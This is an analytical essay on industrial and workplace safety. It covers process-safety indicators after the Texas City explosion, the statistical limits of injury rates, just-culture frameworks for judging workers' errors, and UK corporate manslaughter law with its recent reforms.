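A refinery can have a low injury rate and still be dangerous, because most workplace injuries and major accidents have largely different causes. Most workplace injuries come from falls, vehicles and other hazards to individuals. *Process safety* concerns the escape of the dangerous materials that a plant handles. Such escapes seldom hurt anyone but can kill many people at once. Handrails and safety boots reduce the injury rate but do not make a tower less likely to overflow. Hopkins points out that nobody in the airline industry would judge the safety of flights by how often baggage handlers and other staff are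 injured.

According to the Baker panel, whose report Izundu quotes, BP mistook improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable. Government inspectors also relied on injury rates. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that they concentrated on sites with high rates and made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

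The panel also criticized BP for relying on lagging indicators, but Hopkins thinks this misdiagnosed the problem. BP already had an indicator that was lagging by the panel's own definition and was giving the right warning. The number of spills and other losses of containment at Texas City rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Managers recorded the figure but did little about it, and acting on the right hazard mattered more than having a leading indicator.

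One refinery is enough to show that a good injury record does not guarantee that a site has its major hazards under control, though it cannot show that injury rates and major hazards are unrelated everywhere.

### The British guide and the American tiers

HSE published its guide the year after the explosion, though the work behind it grew out of earlier incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland. The guide uses Reason's picture of defences with holes in them and proposes "dual assurance", which means having a leading and a lagging indicator for every critical control. A company first appoints someone to lead the work and decides which accidents it is worried about. It then lists the controls that should prevent them and defines what each should achieve, which provides the lagging indicator. Next it identifies the activities that result depends on, which provide the leading indicators.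 It sets a limit for each leading indicator, beyond which managers must respond. Finally, it arranges to collect the data and reviews the system periodically.

For a tank's high-level alarm, the desired result is that it sounds when the tank is too full. The lagging indicator could be the number of times it failed to sound, and the leading indicator the share of tests completed on time. Together they are more informative than either alone. If the alarm keeps failing although technicians complete every test, the test itself is probably inadequate, as the ten-second leak check at Eastern Air Lines was.

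In the United States, the Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the main refinery workers' union to write a national standard together. According to slides by Keim, three unions, including that one, withdrew from the drafting committee in August 2009. API published the standard the following year. In its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), the Board accepted the standard but regretted that the committee had included no community leaders, regulatory agencies or environmental groups.

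The fourth and current edition, which API (2026) announced in August 2026, keeps the four tiers of earlier editions. The examples below come from an API (2024) presentation on the third edition.

| Tier | What it counts | Examples | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | A death, an evacuation of the community, an expensive fire | The public |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A minor injury, a cheaper fire | The public |
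| 3 | Challenges to the defences that stop short of tiers 1 and 2 | A safety system has to act; a process exceeds its safe limits | The company |
| 4 | The performance of management systems | Overdue inspections, late training, poor control of fatigue | The company |

API calls tiers 1 and 2 lagging indicators and tiers 3 and 4 leading indicators. The small gas leak is therefore lagging (tier 1 or 2) if it releases more than a set quantity in one hour, and leading (tier 3) if it releases less. This cutoff is arbitrary, but everyone can apply it in the same way.

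The fourth edition also adjusts the damage thresholds for inflation. Under the third edition, a fire reached tier 2 if it did more than $2,500 of damage and tier 1 if it did more than $100,000. Because those thresholds were fixed, inflation gradually moved identical fires into higher tiers, so an unchanged refinery appeared to get worse. The adjustment corrects this, but it could by itself improve a company's figures in the first year.

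Companies keep the information closest to Reason's upstream loops internal. API's justification is that tier 3 and 4 measures vary too much between sites to compare, which is probably true, because one refinery's overdue inspections may matter much more than another's. But outsiders then see only releases that have already had consequences or were large enough to count. The Chemical Safety Board had asked for public reports to include leading indicators as well.

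Decisions about money and staffing remain the hardest to monitor. The Board found that BP had not reviewed how its budget cuts and reorganizations would affect safety, and concluded that such reviews would have made the explosion less likely. It asked the US workplace safety regulator to require these reviews, but the regulator had not done so twenty years after the explosion.

### How much of an injury rate is chance?

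The American injury rate is the number of recordable injuries for every 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Recordable injuries are roughly those that need more than first aid. Companies use the rate to compare contractors, judge managers and decide whether a safety programme has worked.

In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) tested whether the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is a valid measure of safety performance, using 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They fitted statistical models to each company's past rates and checked how well the models predicted later rates. They concluded that 96% to 98% of the variation was random, that useful prediction required at least 100 months of data, and that changes in the injury rate had no discernible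 association with deaths.

Their invented examples show why the problem arises. One company has seven injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours. Another has 24 in six million hours, a rate of 0.8, and appears much safer. But the 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of underlying rates compatible with each record, overlap. They run from 0.69 to 2.95 for the first company and from 0.54 to 1.19 for the second. If the two were equally safe, chance would make the first look at least this much worse about one time in seven. To state a rate of 1.0 reliably to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year.

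The study's total of 3.26 trillion working hours cannot be right, because it would mean that each of the ten companies employed about 11 million people. A thousandth of that total would fit companies of about 11,000 people. The confidence intervals do not depend on this figure, but the error is a reason for caution about the results that come from the companies' data.

Injuries described as "random" still have causes, and the 96% is not a fixed property of injury rates. Suppose a company's underlying risk varies over time, with a standard deviation of 20% of its average. If injuries occur independently, the variance due to chance equals the expected number of injuries. The share of the variation that reflects real changes in risk is then as follows.

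| | One injury expected a month | Ten injuries expected a month |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly figures | 4% | 29% |
| Yearly figures | 32% | 83% |

The monthly figure for the smaller company is close to what Hallowell and colleagues found. A very large employer, or a regulator looking at a whole industry, can learn something from the injury rate, as Hopkins argued, but a contractor with 200 workers can learn almost nothing from a single month's rate.

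The finding about deaths is less certain because deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a weak connection would be hard to detect even in a large set of records. Still, companies that treat a falling injury rate as evidence that deaths will fall are assuming a connection that the study tested for and did not find.

### Does safety climate predict injuries?

Researchers usually test leading indicators against injury figures, so noise in those figures also makes the indicators hard to test. Hallowell and colleagues acknowledge that they did this too. The most studied leading indicator is *safety climate*, which researchers measure by asking workers how seriously their managers take safety.

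In a 2009 meta-analysis, Michael Christian and colleagues found a correlation of roughly −0.4 between a work group's shared view of safety and its accidents and injuries, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation for an individual's own view was only about −0.15.

A poor safety climate may lead to injuries, but people who have just seen a colleague hurt may also think worse of their managers. These figures do not show which came first. Jeremy Beus and colleagues examined the two directions separately in a 2010 meta-analysis and found that climate predicted injuries with a correlation of roughly −0.25, while injuries predicted climate with one of roughly −0.3. A climate survey is therefore partly a lagging indicator.

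A correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in injuries between workplaces. The true relationship may be stronger, since chance variation in injury counts pulls correlations towards zero. Workers' view of their managers' commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor, which agrees with the Swedish comparison of safe and unsafe companies that Reason cited in 1990. But these findings concern injuries to individuals, and Texas City showed that injury rates may reveal little about the risk of explosions.

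### One flagged site in 126

Major accidents are so rare that even an indicator far better than any climate survey could not predict them. Some advocates still promise such predictions. For example, *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* (2016), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, says that a good set of indicators "will serve as your crystal ball".

Suppose that one site in 1,000 has a major accident each year. An indicator flags 80% of the sites that are going to have one, and 10% of the rest. Among 100,000 sites, the numbers would be:

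| | Accident within the year | No accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9,990 | 10,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 89,910 | 89,930 |

Only 80 of the 10,070 flagged sites have an accident, so a regulator who closed them all would needlessly close about 125 sites for each one where an accident would have happened. Managers who ignored the flag would nearly always seem to have been right, and after a few uneventful years they might stop looking at it.

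The usual reply is that indicators are meant to direct repairs. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, accepts that leading measures are "not predictive of the future" but values them because they let managers deal with problems as they develop. The example supports this use, since a flagged site is about 36 times as likely to have an accident as an unflagged one. If repairs halved the risk, repairing all the flagged sites would prevent 40 accidents a year, or one for every 252 sites repaired. Preventing one accident among the unflagged sites would take about 9,000 repairs. If an accident costs $1.5 billion, as Texas City did, the avoided financial loss alone would justify spending up to about $6 million on each flagged site.

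On this view, an indicator need not predict which site will have an accident, but it must still be connected with accidents. If flagged sites were no more dangerous than others, the repairs would be no better targeted than repairs chosen at random. For some measures the connection is fairly obvious. An alarm that fails its test would also have failed in an emergency, so no study of 100,000 sites is needed before repairing it. The case is much weaker for the number of safety meetings held or the percentage of staff who have completed a course. For measures like these, researchers still have to meet the test that Reason set in 1990 by showing that organizations with worse scores have more accidents.

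### When pay depends on the number

At Texas City, cost-cutting determined 50% of most workers' bonuses, and safety, which BP measured by injuries, determined only 10%. In senior managers' individual contracts, health, safety and the environment together usually counted for less than 20%, and process safety did not appear.

Hopkins thinks that even these small rewards helped to lower the reported injury rate. He suggests that a bonus works partly as praise, which may be its only real effect on executives who earn far more from their shares. If he is right that the rewards lowered the rate, the scheme did what it was designed to do, and it drew attention towards falls and vehicle accidents while spills increased.

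The Baker panel recommended making a significant part of people's pay depend on process safety. Hopkins agreed in principle but warned that as soon as a number has consequences, people have a reason to manage the number instead of the danger. Measures of effort are especially vulnerable to this. A manager whose bonus depends on how many people complete a course can shorten the course, and one who has to close 50 audit findings by December can make superficial fixes. They can do this without lying, and may believe they are doing what the company asked.

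Injuries leave more room for interpretation than equipment failures, because the line between first aid and medical treatment is thin. It is harder to lower a count of equipment failures without preventing or concealing failures. *Safety Metrics*, an article in the British safety magazine SHP, describes how bonuses tied to injury rates encourage companies to reclassify injuries or leave them out. Bonuses could do similar damage to near-miss reporting. At the Dutch hospital where staff became more willing to report incidents, a manager paid to reduce the number reported would have lost money.

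Bonuses can also reward luck. If a company averages four recordable injuries a year and its safety never changes, it will still record fewer injuries than the year before about 43% of the time. Managers who receive a bonus whenever the number falls will then be rewarded even though safety has not improved, and may come to believe that whatever they tried that year worked.

Hopkins proposed basing senior managers' objectives on what they each control. A personnel manager can do little about gas leaks but can make sure that safety-critical jobs are adequately staffed. The objective need not be a number, since the chief executive can judge how well the manager has met it. This makes gaming harder, but it relies on the judgement of an executive who may also be under pressure to cut costs. When an indicator of effort shows poor results, Hopkins would have managers first find out why. If a maintenance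 department is behind with its inspections because it has too few technicians, cutting its manager's bonus will not add technicians and may only lead the department to rush its inspections.

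## Judging frontline workers: just culture

If most unsafe acts have causes in the organization, punishing the workers who commit them will often be unfair. It can also be unwise, because managers rely on workers to report the near misses that reveal latent conditions, and workers who expect punishment have good reason not to report them. But a company that promised never to punish anyone would have to tolerate a mechanic who came to work drunk.

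In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) rejected a no-blame culture as "neither feasible nor desirable". He recommended a *just culture*, which protects honest error from punishment but not reckless or malicious conduct. He thought perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts deserve no blame, though he based this figure on experience and gave no data.

### Reason's decision tree

Reason drew a decision tree to help managers identify which unsafe acts deserve blame. Managers are meant to apply it separately to each unsafe act that contributed to an accident or near miss.

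1. *Did the person intend both the act and the harm?* If so, it is sabotage or something similar, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. *Had the person taken alcohol or an unauthorized drug?* This is highly culpable, but less so if the person took the drug for a medical condition.
3. *Was the person knowingly breaking safe operating procedures?* If the act was a slip, the question applies to what the person was doing at the time, because breaking rules makes errors more likely.
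4. *If so, were the procedures available, workable, intelligible and correct?* If they were, the violation may have been reckless. If not, the system induced it.
5. *If the person was not knowingly breaking procedures, might an equally competent and well-motivated person have made the same error in those circumstances?* This is the *substitution test*, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. If the answer is no, managers look for deficiencies in the person's training, selection or experience. If they find any, the system induced the error. Otherwise it may have been negligent.
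6. *If the error passes the substitution test, does the person have a history of unsafe acts?* A history does not make this error more blameworthy, but the person may need more training or a different job.

One of Reason's cases illustrates how the tree is used. In the 1970s, the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi misheard the controller's "seven five zero zero" as "five zero zero zero" and set the autopilot to level out at 5,000 feet, about 300 feet lower than the airfield. When the aircraft came out of cloud, the crew saw the ground little more than 200 feet below, and the captain acted just in time. The co-pilot had picked up a tapeworm on holiday and was treating himself with unauthorized drugs that caused drowsiness and nausea.

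He meant no harm, so he passes the first test. He fails the second, but because he was ill, Reason classified the case as "substance abuse with mitigation". The tree ends there, so a manager who followed it would not ask whether the drugs caused the mistake, or whether a healthy co-pilot might also have confused two such similar instructions. Some later versions go further. NHS Improvement tells managers who find substance abuse to investigate whether anyone could have recognized and dealt with it earlier. The electricity company Hydro Tasmania (2026) asks whether the supervisor knew about the behaviour, and one possible outcome is coaching for the supervisor.

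### Problems with the substitution test

Failing the substitution test does not always mean a worker is to blame. Before the Clapham Junction rail disaster of 1988, a technician wired a signal box wrongly. A properly trained technician would not have worked as he did, so he fails the test. But he was largely self-taught, and the railway had not trained or supervised him adequately. Reason therefore regarded his mistake as a system-induced error.

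The result of the substitution test also depends on its wording. Johnston asked whether a replacement would probably have behaved differently. Suppose that competent nurses misread a label once in 1,000 times. A replacement would almost certainly have read it correctly, so the nurse who misread it fails the test, as would anyone who made a rare mistake. Reason suggested also asking the worker's peers whether they could be sure of never making the same kind of mistake. Hardly any honest peer could be sure of that, so almost everyone passes. A better question is whether a competent colleague in the same conditions would have been about as likely to make the mistake. If so, the hospital should change the label.

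The question about earlier unsafe acts has a different weakness, because a bad record may be due to chance, as with accident proneness. If managers compile records from incident reports, the people who report their mistakes most honestly will also appear to have the worst records.

### Marx's three kinds of behaviour

David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, brought just culture into health care. Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”*, described four overlapping kinds of conduct: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violations of rules. By the time of PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he had reduced them to three. *Human error* is inadvertent. *At-risk behaviour* is a shortcut that increases risk, although the person believes it is right. *Recklessness* is a choice to put others in harm's way. Under a chart from the University of Maryland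 Medical System (2020), which combines these categories with Reason's tree, managers should console people after an error, coach them after at-risk behaviour and consider corrective action for recklessness. They must also look for a system failure in every case.

An example from Marx's 2001 guide shows how his scheme can differ from Reason's. A new phlebotomist draws a patient's blood, knowing that she must label the tubes at the bedside. The bright lights annoy the patient, so the phlebotomist turns them off quickly and labels the tubes at the nurses' station instead. There she picks up another tube by mistake and puts the patient's name on it. The hospital uses that sample to choose blood for the patient, who has a moderately severe reaction to the transfusion.

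Under Reason's tree, the phlebotomist's act is a "possible reckless violation", because she knowingly broke a procedure that seems to have been workable. Marx concluded that she was not reckless, because she did not see a serious risk in labelling the tubes elsewhere. Under his later scheme, she would receive coaching. The word "possible" allows for Marx's conclusion, but a manager using Reason's tree starts by suspecting recklessness.

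Marx has the better approach to this case. He asked whether the phlebotomist would have admitted where she labelled the tubes if she had expected discipline for breaking the rule. If she had claimed to follow the procedure, the hospital would not have known how the mistake happened. One American airline found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy. Punishing every such violation would have given its mechanics a reason to hide part of the explanation for most mishaps.

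Marx also wanted managers to judge a person's choice regardless of the outcome. Parkland Hospital in Dallas had instead given nurses points for medication errors based partly on the outcome. A harmless outcome added five points, and a patient's death added 70. A nurse with more than 55 points could lose her job, so a single fatal error was enough, however understandable. Marx estimated that an intoxicated nurse whose error did no harm might score only 10 to 20.

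### What European law protects

The European Union wrote just culture into aviation law in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others must report events that may pose a significant risk, normally within 72 hours. In return, employers may not penalize them or anyone else mentioned in a report on the basis of what it contains, and nobody may use the report against any of these people in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. Governments must not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches of the law that they know about only from a report.

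This protection does not cover wilful misconduct. It also does not cover a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility that caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. The limit on government proceedings is subject to national criminal law, and injured people can still sue if national law allows it.

The regulation is unclear about deliberate shortcuts. It defines a just culture as one that does not tolerate "wilful violations", but removes protection for "wilful misconduct". It defines neither term. A mechanic who knowingly skips a test because he thinks it pointless has committed a violation, though perhaps not misconduct. Each organization must write its own just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives, so whether the mechanic is protected may vary between airlines.

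Enforcement has also been uneven. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)733* (2020) identified 11 member states that had not designated a body to enforce these protections. In small companies, colleagues could often work out whom an anonymized report was about. The European Commission (2021) added that most member states still needed to improve arrangements between their aviation and judicial authorities.

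### Who draws the line?

Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, objected that all such schemes treat blameworthiness as a property of the act, when it is a judgement that people make afterwards. To answer the seemingly factual questions in Reason's tree, somebody has to decide what counts as a deficiency in training or a workable procedure. Dekker therefore thought it more important to ask who draws the line between acceptable and blameworthy acts than where it lies. Under an earlier European directive, for example, governments promised not to prosecute people who reported incidents unless they had been grossly negligent, but the governments' own courts decided what counted as gross negligence. Regulation 376/2014 did not remove this difficulty.

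Dekker described a British surgeon in New Zealand who faced manslaughter charges after three patients died during or soon after his operations. A prosecutor could see a crime. A hospital manager could point out that the surgeon had no regular junior staff and had to operate with medical students, and a professional body could question its own checks on surgeons from abroad. Each account is incomplete and suggests a different remedy.

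Marx's own remarks support part of this objection. He estimated that doctors on their rounds follow hand-washing standards only about half the time, and said this can look reckless to outsiders even though hospitals tolerate it. In his view, what counts as reckless ultimately depends on the local culture. If so, a hospital cannot settle the matter with a chart alone, but it could still judge more fairly by having the worker's peers decide, as Reason suggested, and hiding from them whether the patient was harmed.

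In a later edition of *Just Culture*, Dekker contrasted retributive and restorative accountability. An organization taking the retributive approach asks which rule someone broke, how serious the breach was and what the consequences should be. Under the restorative approach, it asks who was hurt, what they need and who is responsible for meeting those needs. After an overdose, the family may need an explanation and practical help. The nurse may need support and can help by describing exactly what happened, while managers may have an obligation to both the family and the nurse to provide a safer pump.

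Turner, Dekker and colleagues reported in 2022 that a restorative approach significantly improved the inclusion of the people affected, the experience of staff involved in incidents and the quality of the recommendations. These benefits concern how an organization responds to an incident and do not show that fewer people were harmed later. The approach also offers less protection against a worker who has no interest in repairing the damage and intends to carry on as before.

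### When the system becomes an excuse

Blackman and Hester (2011), in *Pendulum Shifts, Context, Error, and Personal Accountability*, argued that their employer, Idaho National Laboratory, had moved too far from individual accountability. Its investigators tended to attribute all undesired behaviour to "latent organizational weaknesses" without asking why a person had acted as they did, so they recommended corrective actions that did not work. Blackman and Hester proposed asking workers harder questions, including whether they had consciously taken an unjustifiable risk, and also asking why the organization had allowed each weakness to persist.

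They gave no figures for how often this happened or whether their questions helped. Their concern is still plausible, because an investigator who writes "inadequate procedure" after every event explains no more than one who always writes "human error". Reason had a related worry about morale, because front-line workers usually know who the habitual rule-breakers are and lose faith in a disciplinary system that ignores them.

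Holding individuals to account can also help correct the system. In the Winchester crash, for example, FAA managers' failure to act against a pilot with a history of breaking flight rules was a latent condition.

### Does fear of punishment stop people reporting?

Several changes in policy or practice have preceded large changes in the number of reports.

| Where | What changed | Reports |
|---|---|---|
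| Air traffic control, cited by Dekker | Prosecutors charged controllers over a near miss | Fell by 50% |
| British Airways, 1990–1995 | A new reporting system, with discipline only in rare cases | More than trebled |
| NASA's reporting system for US aviation | No penalty for most inadvertent violations that pilots reported within ten days | Rose from about 400 a month at first to over 2,000 by the mid-1990s |
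| European aviation after 2015 | Regulation 376/2014 | Rose notably, according to the European Commission |

All four cases suggest that people report more when they feel safe, but none included a comparison group. British Airways introduced its policy along with a new system for collecting reports, and the European regulation both required organizations to set up reporting systems and protected the people who used them. The growth in NASA's reports may partly reflect more pilots hearing about the scheme. The prosecution is the most direct test because it suddenly changed the threat of punishment, but Dekker took the 50% figure from another author and did not give the number of reports.

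More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Reason described a Swedish study in which a new reporting scheme produced more suggestions for improvement but no significant fall in the accident rate. In a follow-up, workers learned to recognize critical incidents, and injuries became 56% less severe but no less frequent. At British Airways, the number of reports rated severe or high risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995, though the airline's own staff assigned the ratings. Europe's accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation came into force, but the Commission could not separate the regulation's effect from that of other safety measures.

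Whether punishment makes people more careful is also disputed. Dekker argues in *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist* that threats teach workers to avoid getting caught. Marx quotes the drafters of the Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal law, who thought that the threat of punishment gives people an extra motive to take care. Both effects are possible. A threat might persuade a nurse to make a second check, but it could not stop her from misreading a label. To compare the two effects, researchers would have to count errors without relying on reports, because a threat that only stopped people from reporting errors would look like an improvement in safety.

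There is even less evidence that just-culture programmes change who is disciplined. PSNet's *Making Just Culture a Reality* describes a survey in which staff at one health organization judged the same behaviour more harshly if it had caused harm. Marx found that hospital staff had very different ideas of accountability for a doctor and a nurse who had both failed to clean their hands. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* reports that some organizations claim to have a just culture while their personnel policies contradict it. None of these findings shows that a programme works, though they do show why one might be needed. A hospital could test its programme by comparing disciplinary records from before and after it began, to see whether penalties for similar conduct still differed between doctors and nurses, or depending on whether a patient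 was harmed.

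## Prosecuting organizations: corporate manslaughter

A just culture can protect a worker from punishment for an honest error, but it doesn't settle who should be held responsible for the conditions that led to the error. One option is to prosecute the organization. The law treats a company as a person that can own property, make contracts and commit crimes. But a company has no mind, so English courts had to decide whose gross negligence counted as the company's.

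### One guilty person at the top

Under the *identification doctrine*, a company was guilty of manslaughter only if a person who embodied its "directing mind and will", usually a director, was personally guilty. Prosecutors charged the Herald's operator, by then called P&O European Ferries (Dover), along with seven individuals. In 1990 the judge stopped the case against the company because there was not enough evidence to convict any of the senior people who might have embodied it. The case still confirmed that a company could be charged with manslaughter, as Roper (2022) notes in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*.

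Sheen had found sloppiness at every level of the company, but a manslaughter conviction required enough fault in one person. Over several years, different managers had set the number of deck officers, pressed for early sailings, left the doors out of the standing orders and refused the bridge lights. Judges rejected *aggregation*, the adding together of such failings, in a case arising from the Herald inquest and again after the 1997 Southall rail crash.

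Latent conditions are very often spread across several people's decisions. Suppose a factory has four safeguards, and four managers each remove one over ten years. Each manager believes the other three are still in place, so each decision is careless at worst. Together, the decisions leave the workers with no protection. None of the managers is guilty of manslaughter, so under the identification doctrine the company is not guilty either.

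The refusal to aggregate is based on the principle that manslaughter is a grave charge, and four minor lapses by different people do not make any of them guilty of it. But the factory also failed to keep track of its safeguards, and this failure belonged to the organization even if no single manager was responsible for it.

Roper reports that prosecutors charged 30 companies under the old law and convicted eight, all of them small. Directors of large companies are rarely as close to a death as the director of a small firm, who may be standing beside the machine. The Home Office acknowledged that the doctrine made it almost impossible to convict a large company.

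### What the 2007 Act changed

The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* came into force in April 2008. It created an offence that only organizations can commit, called corporate homicide in Scotland and corporate manslaughter in the rest of the UK. Prosecutors must prove four things:

1. *Duty.* The organization owed the dead person a duty of care, for example as an employer, an occupier of premises or a supplier of services.
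2. *Gross breach.* Its conduct fell "far below what can reasonably be expected" in the circumstances.
3. *Causation.* The way it managed or organized its activities caused the death.
4. *Senior management.* The way its senior managers ran those activities was a "substantial element" in the breach.

Senior managers are people who play a significant role in running the whole organization or a substantial part of it, or in deciding how to run it. Roper explains that prosecutors can now combine the conduct of several senior managers, even if none of them was grossly negligent individually. This removes the main obstacle in the factory example if the four managers were senior enough.

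The Act also allows a jury to consider whether "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" encouraged a breach of safety law or made people tolerate it. Under it, prosecutors at a trial over the Herald could have used the managers' jokes about door lights as evidence against the company itself. They would still have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the breach caused the deaths, a much higher standard than the 66% likelihood that the Australian investigators used.

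The offence largely exempts some of the people whom Reason named as sources of latent conditions. It does not cover a public authority's decisions on public policy, including how to allocate public resources. It also excludes most duties that arise from statutory inspections, so a regulator that missed an obvious danger would usually be safe from prosecution.

The main penalty is an unlimited fine. A court can also order the organization to publicize its conviction, or make a *remedial order* requiring it to correct the breach and any deficiency in its policies, systems or practices that the breach reveals. Remedial orders could therefore address what Reason called failure types, but courts had made none by April 2021. Roper's explanation is that safety regulators should have ordered improvements long before a trial.

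### Convictions and fines

By April 2021 prosecutors had charged 42 organizations and won convictions against 29, all private companies. Twenty of the 29 pleaded guilty. About 86% of the convicted companies had a turnover of no more than £10 million. Only one, CAV Aerospace, was large under the sentencing guidelines, which define a large organization as one with a turnover above £50 million.

The table shows some of the fines for corporate manslaughter. The earlier cases come from Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases* (2017) and the later ones from *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026), a review by the law firm Kingsley Napley.

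| Company | Sentenced | What happened | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotswold Geotechnical | 2011 | An unsupported pit collapsed on a geologist | £385,000 |
| Lion Steel | 2012 | A worker fell through a factory roof | £480,000 |
| Mobile Sweepers | 2014 | A road-sweeping truck crushed a man repairing it | £8,000 |
| Greenfeeds | 2022 | Two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed | £2 million |
| FDS Waste Services | 2023 | A reversing loader hit a worker | £640,000 |
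| Ward Recycling | 2024 | A loading shovel hit an agency worker | £1.75 million |
| Stonehurst Estates | 2024 | A building collapsed on a labourer | £450,000 |
| Cotswold Rainwater Services | 2026 | An engineer working on gutters was electrocuted | £450,000 |

According to Roper, fines under the Act averaged just over £300,000 by 2021, compared with about £35,500 under the old law. Mobile Sweepers, which had only £12,000 in assets, paid the lowest fine, £8,000. The judge said that a larger company would have paid nearer £1 million. Of the 29 convicted companies, 16 later went into liquidation or disappeared from the register of companies. Some had stopped trading before they were sentenced, so a fine could not make them repair their latent conditions.

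Critics often call the Act a failure because it has led to fewer prosecutions than the 10 to 13 extra a year that the government predicted. Roper replies that the government also described this figure as 3% to 4% of work-related deaths, and that such deaths have since become rarer. She therefore calculates that there should have been 40 to 60 prosecutions in the first ten years of cases. The actual number, 42, is near the bottom of that range. This is a fair defence of the number of cases but not of which companies were prosecuted, since Parliament had acted partly because the old law could not reach large companies.

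### Why large firms still have an advantage

The result of the senior-management test can depend on the size of the organization. A parliamentary committee that examined the draft law considered a death caused by very senior managers at a factory. If the factory were a small company's only site, the company would be liable. If it were one of ten, the company might escape liability because the factory's managers might not be managing a "substantial part" of the business. The same latent condition, created by people doing the same job, could lead to a conviction in one company but not in the other.

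In Roper's figures, five of the 13 failed prosecutions involved large or very large organizations. Prosecutors therefore convicted one of the six such organizations they charged, compared with 28 of the other 36. If size made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

There are other possible explanations besides the test. Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust spent nearly £500,000 on its defence before a judge dismissed the charge, whereas some small firms did not enter a plea. Prosecutors also have an easier alternative in ordinary health and safety law, under which they need only prove that an organization exposed people to an unreasonable risk. The regulator wins about 92% of its cases. Several large companies pleaded guilty to a safety offence while prosecutors left the manslaughter charge unresolved.

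Roper concludes that there have been few convictions mainly because of this enforcement environment, not the senior-management test. She notes that courts have hardly had to interpret the test, but this is weak evidence that it does little harm. Prosecutors who expect to fail the test will avoid cases where it would matter and choose firms whose director was plainly in charge, so it could protect large companies without ever being argued over in court.

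Even after a conviction, small companies face larger guideline fines relative to their turnover. For a company with a turnover of £1 million, the guideline range is £180,000 to £800,000, or 18% to 80% of turnover. For one with a turnover of £100 million, it is £3 million to £20 million, or 3% to 20%. Judges can adjust the fine to what a company can afford, and can go above the range for very large organizations.

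### The reforms of 2023 and 2026

Parliament has since widened the identification doctrine itself. From December 2023, a company was guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a senior manager committed it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this rule to all criminal offences from 29 June 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May's briefing *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that prosecutors had not yet brought a case under the 2023 rule when the new law passed.

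Prosecutors now have a second way to convict a company over a death. If a senior manager commits gross negligence manslaughter at work, the company is guilty of it too. A court convicted a senior manager at Greenfeeds of manslaughter and sentenced her to 13 years in prison. If the new rule had applied, her guilt would have been enough to convict the company, without separate proof that its management was grossly deficient.

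The new rule does little about dispersed latent conditions, however. As Travers Smith's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* points out, prosecutors must still prove gross negligence manslaughter against the individual manager. More people can now make a company guilty, but one of them must still be individually guilty. In the factory with four missing safeguards, prosecutors would have to rely on the 2007 Act.

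A company cannot defend itself under section 250 by showing that it had good procedures, even if it had searched diligently for its weaknesses. Prosecutors may, however, take its procedures into account when deciding whether a case is in the public interest.

### Charging the missing system in Canada

In Alberta, prosecutors can charge a company directly with lacking a safety system. A worker died in Edmonton in December 2023 after falling through a roof. The Government of Alberta's *Company fined for a workplace fatality* (2026) reports that the main contractor, Arbutus Landscaping, pleaded guilty to failing to establish a system or process to ensure compliance with safety law. The company paid $318,000. The charge described a latent condition and did not depend on the guilt of any manager.

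Alberta's courts can also direct money towards prevention. The Government of Alberta's *Company sentenced for workplace fatality* (2026) describes the sentence given to a manufacturer, Rylex Machine & Supply, after a lathe killed a worker. The company was fined only $1,000, but had to give $216,000 to a technical institute for a new lathe and safety education. It must also complete listed improvements to its safety systems or knowledge during two years of enhanced supervision. Britain's remedial orders could serve a similar purpose if courts used them.

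These are safety offences, not homicide, and Britain has comparable ones. They are easier to prove partly because they do not blame the company for a killing, but bereaved families may find them inadequate for the same reason. Canada's Criminal Code goes further by allowing courts to combine the conduct of several employees in cases of criminal negligence, although senior officers must also have departed markedly from the expected standard of care.

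### The Swiss cheese defence at the Post Office inquiry

Senior people can also use Reason's ideas to argue that they should not be blamed. The British Post Office's faulty accounting system, Horizon, created shortfalls for which the Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches. A public inquiry examined how this happened and why the government, which owned the Post Office, did not stop it. The Department for Business and Trade (2024) cited Reason's 1990 paper in a footnote to its closing statement, which made the paper part of the inquiry's evidence.

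The department wrote that Horizon was where "the holes in the 'Swiss Cheese' aligned". It argued that every risk management system has gaps, that extra layers of oversight can make matters worse, and that about a hundred ministers share responsibility for more than 400 public bodies. It concluded that it would be "wrong to lay blame at the feet of Ministers" because they did not all concentrate on occasional complaints about Horizon.

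The paper is a poor choice for this purpose. It does not use the cheese metaphor, and Reason traced latent failures mainly to senior decision makers in it. The paper supports the department's general point that no defence is perfect, but it does not support excusing the people at the top for that reason.

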